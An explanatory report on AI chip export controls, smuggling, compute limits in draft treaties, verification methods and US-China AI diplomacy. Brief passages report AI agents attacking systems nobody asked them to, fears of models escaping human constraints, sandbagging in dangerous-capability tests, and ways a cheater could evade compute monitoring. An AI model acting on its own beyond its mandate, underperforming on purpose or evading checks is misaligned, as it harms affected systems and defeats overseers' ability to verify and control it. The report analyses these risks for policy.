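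The timing had domestic and foreign causes. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was under pressure after allegations that it had ignored smuggling, and that Trump often takes such steps before meeting Xi. Beijing promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

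Most countries can buy a nuclear reactor if they accept full inspections, but under these controls China cannot get unrestricted access to chips by accepting inspections or limiting its AI development. The United States has not limited its own AI development. The controls are evidence of how well suppliers can withhold chips, but they give China no reason to join a treaty unless someone offers access in return.

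### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

Some of the evidence for chip smuggling comes from customs records. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each country records goods in transit.

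In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) describes how hard it can be to trace chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented computing to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. When Nvidia audited it, about 50,000 chips were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since December 2025.

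In another case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, when all the data centres in Thailand together had only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the local power supply would have had reason to question it.

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally until November 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and reports a forecast, made before the rules changed, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

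Enforcing the rental rule will mean finding out who really owns a data centre's customers. That may be easier than searching cargo, since a data centre has a fixed address and keeps accounts. But a customer can split its orders among shell companies so that each stays below the threshold.

### What China can make for itself

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia will produce about 28 times as much total computing power as Huawei, which the paper rounds to 25 times.

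The same chip has half the computing power of an H100. If it is typical of Huawei's output, the 1.5 million chips add up to about 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than Chinese companies are renting abroad this year.

The controls explain much of this gap. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Huawei also needs memory that China struggles to make. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Still, Chinese chips were behind before 2022, and the controls also gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the controls.

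### China's choke point in rare earths

China has its own choke point in rare earths, metals used in lasers and in the strong magnets inside motors, missiles and precision machinery. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined about 90%.

In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within two months some foreign car plants had to stop work. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in May, then lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to resume rare earth shipments.

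China went further that October, announcing that even foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of their value. Uses in advanced chips would be reviewed case by case. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend those rules for a year, along with an American rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials expected the 2026 summit to focus on carrying out that agreement.

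The Chinese threat worked quickly because manufacturers held small stocks. It may weaken as other countries build refineries, which takes years but doesn't require a machine as hard to copy as ASML's. China also has more to lose from a break in the chip trade, as Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Even so, a treaty that banned supplying chips to non-parties would hurt its members much more if China were the non-party than if the non-party had nothing to withhold.

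### How chips differ from CFCs and uranium

A country that loses its supply of CFCs soon runs short because its factories use them up, but chips keep working for years after delivery. How much this protects a country outside the treaty depends on whether other countries are still adding chips.

Suppose an outsider has 2 million of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or 12%, and can get no more. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued, the outsider's share would drop to 3.5% within a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds a growth rate of 2.5 times a year for recent sales, at which the share would drop a little more slowly. But if a treaty stopped everyone from adding chips, the outsider would keep its 12%. Withholding chips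 is therefore a powerful way to leave a rival behind in a race, but a much weaker way to press it to join countries that have stopped adding chips.

The outsider in the example could also use its chips to carry out twenty training runs at once, each roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. In practice, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second during training, so 100,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough for one such run.

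Advanced chips are harder to make in secret than enriched uranium. Centrifuge plants are easy to hide, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on machines that ASML installs and services. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to looking for secret data centres. They add that export controls make this tracking easier by keeping the chips in fewer countries.

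A first bomb takes the same amount of uranium in any year, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years. In a recent example from Stanford HAI, better-chosen training data let a small open model match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Those benchmarks measure only part of a model's ability, but a limit on the number of chips would have to fall over time to keep the same effect.

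Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might be linked for a large run, so inspectors could not concentrate on a few giant data centres.

### Copying the finished model

After training, a developer no longer needs most of those chips to reproduce the model. A model's parameters, also called weights, are stored as a file, and a trillion of them at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike CFCs and uranium, which have to be produced for each new user, a model can be copied for almost nothing. Once a company publishes the weights, no government can recall them. According to Morrison Foerster, the American rule of November 2026 also removed the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

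A competitor can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. The competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It skips much of the trial and error that the original developer paid for.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both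 sides have an interest in their version, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question.

Chinese AI models are only slightly behind the best closed models, given how far behind China is in chips. Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to calculate that on 3 December the best model with published weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer delay in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and action against distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

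These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real gap is larger. Benchmark scores may also overstate a distilled model's ability, because it can learn to answer test-like questions without matching the original model on other tasks. Even if the real gap were a year, it would be far shorter than the four years between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's.

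A treaty that withheld chips would therefore do little to keep existing abilities from spreading. It would do more to stop outsiders from going beyond those abilities, because distillation helps a follower catch up but helps much less in overtaking the leader. But if the parties kept training stronger models and selling access to them, outsiders would keep following a few months behind.

### How long the choke points will last

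Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. They think Chinese advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive before then. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits and linking 8,192 chips into a single system. But its AI chips won't be stacked until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own in 2028. Communication between so many weaker chips also slows them down.

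Others believe that the controls are hastening the end of the lead they are meant to protect. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called them "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese buyers and engineers towards Huawei. His company stood to gain sales from looser rules. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

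The two views on hardware differ less than they seem to, since a prototype is several years from a factory that makes chips reliably and in volume. The Western lead will probably last until about 2030 if the supplier governments keep cooperating. American policy since 2025 makes that far from certain, and licensed exports of chips or memory could shorten China's delay more than any invention.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they question the value of the lead in hardware. Each year it takes fewer chips to build an AI system with a given ability, so a country can fall further behind in hardware and still become able to build the systems a treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart also warn that most methods of checking compliance with an AI agreement would need years of research before anyone could use them. Governments that wait for those methods may have less control over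 the chip supply by the time they negotiate.

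## Draft agreements to limit advanced AI

Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would rely on the small number of chip suppliers to limit advanced AI. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and offer the draft as a goal to work towards.

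The United States and China would lead the coalition. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

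The main limits concern computing:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing one.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared site that inspectors can visit.

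People could go on using existing models, and smaller training runs would need no permission. The limit is still severe, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as much computing as the limit allows. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

Other drafts would allow larger training runs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the limits in four complete proposals. *Building the Pause Button* would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would allow runs as large as the largest in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

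### What the 16-chip limit allows

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, about 40% of its top speed. Sixteen together perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives the first row of this table.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
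| 80 | 4 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues are less optimistic. They assume that a cheater uses less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed, and keeps the chips busy half the time. Sixteen chips would then need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. On either estimate, a small group could pass the lower threshold unnoticed but would need years to pass the upper one.

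Five such groups working together could do it in a year. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second or work jointly on a task. It also bans research into training models across scattered sites.

Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, and 16 chips could train it in 18 days. The parties could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

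### Banning research

The draft would restrict research into methods that make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

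To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project taking a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

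*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes further checks. Inspectors could look for new methods in the code of approved training runs, or use software that detects AI-written text to find forbidden training data. These checks work only on monitored chips. Because running an existing model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster to be confident that nobody was using one for banned research.

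None of the treaties in the earlier sections required governments to close down a branch of civilian science. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but their calculations support the claim that a limit on computing alone would lose its effect within a few years. The treaty would then depend on its restrictions on research, which are the hardest of its rules to verify.

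### Following new chips and finding old ones

Monitoring new chips is the easier part. Inspectors would start at the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the processors but could not easily sign a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

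After delivery, inspectors could count the chips on site, or the chips could help to prove where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes inspections as an established method and location checks based on response time as a new one. In such a check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that takes two milliseconds cannot have come from more than 300 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart identify the main weakness as the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies, because someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

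Millions of chips are already in use, and each government would have to find those on its own territory. It could demand declarations, compare them with sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. The draft's article on chips allows 120 days for this. An appendix sets a slower schedule:

1. On the first day, the authorities begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.
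2. By day 10 they have found those above 1,000.
3. By day 100 they have found those above 100.
4. The smallest covered clusters may take two years.

The slower schedule is more realistic, but it still depends on the government wanting to find the chips, and a government could hide some of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

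Satellites can find large data centres but may miss small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample of four is tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. But the owners of these data centres were not hiding them, and a site that a state tried to conceal might be harder to find.

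Satellites would probably miss a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which could break the strict limit in 29 days. The 16-chip rule may work well against companies and private owners, because governments can search their records. But if a state is determined to evade the rule, its rivals could verify only a much looser limit from outside.

### Checking what the chips compute

Declared chips pose a different problem, because the same data centre can answer users' questions or train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how the chips are being used. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

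| Method | How it works | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a signed record of their work | Basic versions exist, but a capable government could probably hack them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Researchers have outlined designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use reveals work that the operator did not declare | Meters exist, and researchers are testing ways to read them |
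| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in return for protection | Governments could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Governments could start now |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | Already in use, but hard for others to confirm |

Suppose a company declares that it used its chips for a month to answer users' questions. It stores records of the work, and inspectors rerun random pieces on a small computer cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, those pieces of the declaration were true. The inspectors then use power readings to estimate the chips' total work and check that the declared work accounts for all of it.

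In a month, 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a 1% gap in the accounts would be enough to hide a run at the strict limit. Inspectors at a large reprocessing plant face the same difficulty with plutonium. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that smaller violations may fall within the margin of error.

Tests in 2026 made some progress on detecting AI training from power readings. When many chips train a model together, they typically compute and exchange results in step, so their electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training when an operator hides it among declared work for users. Over a long run, the method caught most cheats within a day. A cheat who knew about the meter might avoid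 training in step, but the training would be somewhat slower. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded the electric current of newer chips, again with training hidden in other work. Others can test their methods on these recordings.

Network taps, which would record the traffic of an AI cluster, are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by readiness. Governments can already use inspections, power monitoring and export controls, but the tools a treaty needs most are still in research, including meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model and off-switches in the hardware.

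A simpler option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions in text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. But 128 isolated H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors under the MIRI draft would need smaller groups of chips or further checks.

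*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. That processor could certify that a company had trained a model with less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Until something like it exists, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site and switch off any chips whose work they could not verify.

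All these checks are easier if no existing model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models probably could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. Models have improved considerably since then, so a treaty signed now might also require monitoring how people use existing models, which is harder than checking that nobody trains a new one.

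### The precedents for each rule

Scher and colleagues cite earlier agreements in support of almost every article. They add that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Several of their examples have a poor or mixed record.

| Proposed rule | Precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training runs | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships | The naval powers scrapped dozens of ships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits lapsed |
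| Inspectors at chip factories | A 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile plants for 13 years | The United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Cameras in data centres | The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras | They help only where a government lets the agency in |
| Limits on research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made much nuclear research secret by default | It was a national law that bound no other country |
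| Challenge inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention | No party has ever requested one |
| Force against violators | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 | Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium |

The MIRI draft's challenge inspections would be weaker than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires the whole council to agree. With only the United States and China on the council, each could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling that it had broken the treaty.

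Each of the two powers would also run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learned. If one found credible evidence that the other was building superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing chips and bombing data centres. Diplomacy and sanctions should come first unless time is short. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but neither nuclear power could count on the other to keep that promise.

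### Secrets and rule by two

A company that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors could not take copies, and another article would require governments to get the owner's consent before using a model they did not train. But the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned about compliance, unfiltered, so a French or Indian company would have to reveal its methods to its two strongest foreign competitors. Chemical companies accepted inspections only after helping to write rules that protected their secrets. AI companies would have more reason to insist on such rules, because an inspector could remember a training method and share it at home.

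Scher and colleagues acknowledge that central control of chips and surveillance of researchers could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument may persuade readers who think such a system is close. Those who think it is distant would have to accept a definite increase in state power to prevent a concentration of power that might not happen.

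Other countries would also have little say. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run in the world. India has for decades resented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and that treaty at least gives its ordinary members a voice at review conferences. The MIRI draft would also have the two powers convene a conference of all parties every three years, but they could ignore its advice.

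The draft puts the two main AI developers in charge of the council, although the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply. The coalition could not keep chips from outsiders without help from the Netherlands and South Korea, both key producing states, so these two could probably demand seats in return. Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the council admit states with particular leverage over AI.

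### Outsiders and members that leave

Ordinary members would gain access to AI chips and the right to make them, under supervision. Parties would normally refuse to supply non-parties with AI chips or chipmaking equipment. They would also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. This restriction is much broader than the ozone treaty's list of products. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, unless the parties decided to stop that too.

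The wider embargo, which covers ordinary electronics, would give the treaty leverage that withholding AI chips alone might not. Losing AI chips hurts an outsider most while other countries are racing ahead, and the treaty would end that race. But the members would also lose a great deal of trade from an embargo that wide, which makes the threat less believable.

No article sets how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. A state that left would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and surrender or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms are meant to stop a country from building up its industry as a member and then leaving, but they depend on the departing government's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in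 which each power could permanently switch off the other's chips.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members give only four months' notice before withdrawing. He points out that the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members that had to wait a year to leave could fall behind. A shorter notice period protects members from outsiders but gives them less time to respond when another member leaves.

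The draft has no end date. Its limits would last until researchers had a long record of solving problems in AI safety and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Finke found no exact conditions for ending a treaty in the agreements he surveyed, including the main nuclear, biological and environmental ones. He suggests a fixed period of restraint during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

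Even a fixed pause becomes harder to police over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. If the world keeps making chips during those years, a secret project can catch up to the paused frontier in less time each year. A project that would need a year to catch up at the start might need three months with four times the computing power. The MIRI draft allows the council to cap chip production for this reason.

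Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path to binding limits. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. The two countries would adopt binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues call this one possible path and do not recommend it over others.

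### An IAEA for AI

Other proposals would supervise AI development without halting it. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect projects above a certain level of computing power or ability and test whether they met safety standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea the following month.

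The IAEA is an attractive model for an AI inspectorate because it inspects rival countries without running their nuclear industries. Unlike the IAEA, however, an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its thresholds. If it also relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China, the two countries it most needed to restrain, could veto any action against themselves.

Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons in a wider set of security agreements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. They stress strong verification, a balance of power among members, rules that can keep up with technology, protection for secrets, rewards for joining and real enforcement. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. By these standards, the MIRI draft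 does well on verification and on rules that can change quickly, but badly on the balance of power.

A safety standard is easier to accept than a ban but can be harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs mainly need to know how much computing took place. For a safety standard, they must also confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses, and that the test measures what it should. Confidential computing can help with the first problem by letting inspectors run a test without seeing the model's weights. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. The second problem is more serious because, as Petrie and colleagues note, a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

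### Safety standards in return for chips

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed enforcing common AI standards through trade. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met the standards. Certified countries would refuse to buy goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The organisation would inspect governments instead of companies, much as existing bodies audit national rules on aviation safety, so fewer foreigners would see company secrets. The system would work only if the organisation was willing to deny certification to an important country.

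Unlike current American export controls, this would give an excluded country a way back in. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that exporters could check how buyers use the chips instead of refusing sales to whole countries. Chip companies would keep more customers, and buyers would have a reason to accept inspections.

But a country could qualify, stock up on chips and then drop the standards, since chips keep working for years. The sealed processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could close this gap by requiring an up-to-date licence to keep running, so a country that lost its certificate would gradually lose the use of its chips. This would not affect chips already in use, which run without a licence. Buyers of the new processors would have to trust whoever issued the licences not to withhold them in an unrelated dispute. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could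 share that power.

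## What the United States and China could trade for limits on AI

All the draft agreements depend on the United States and China restraining their own AI industries. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for dealing with incidents. By the American account, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how anyone trains a model.

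### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it AI in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

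In the passages of their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), neither government defined an incident or promised to report one. The two governments planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but some analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) thought these lower-level contacts could make relations more stable.

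Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

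Bessent is the only source for that agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations, and the second wording could leave out smaller strikes. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with such an agreement but does not confirm it.

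In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). If Bessent is right, the new understanding extends that principle to other weapons, but he described no way to check compliance. The phrase "minimum guardrails" has also been linked to the meeting, but it does not appear in the Reuters report, which mentions only unspecified "other safeguards".

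It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but Bessent did not mention a separate session. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who wants to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

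Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recounts that in January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought slowing AI development was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

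In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit the speed of development, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

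*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's September proposal, but that the November plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Amodei design it, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that favour the leading company can still reduce the danger, but a rival government has the same reasons to be suspicious of them as a rival company does.

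*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who suspect that both sides of the American debate over an AI moratorium want to contain China. They could point to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who opposed a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China.

In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chinese leaders may believe this and still distrust an American plan that would leave the United States ahead.

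### Why China would refuse a freeze

An agreement that froze both countries' AI development at its current level would preserve the American lead. Suppose that being first to build a far more powerful AI is worth 100, and that the leader has a 70% chance of being first. Racing also exposes both countries to a danger that each counts as a loss of 20. A freeze removes the danger but delays the benefits of AI and keeps the follower in second place.

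| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 70 − 20 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Both freeze | 80 | 5 |

The freeze is worth 85 to the two countries together, compared with 60 for the race. The follower still refuses the freeze because it would get 5, instead of 10 from the race. The leader gains 30 from the freeze, so it could offer the follower a side payment of between 5 and 30 and leave both better off.

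Whether the United States and China could both gain from a freeze depends on how dangerous they think the race is. If each counted the danger as a loss of less than 7.5, the race would be worth more in total than the freeze, and no side payment could make both prefer the freeze. Governments that disagree about recursive self-improvement may therefore also disagree about whether they have anything to bargain over.

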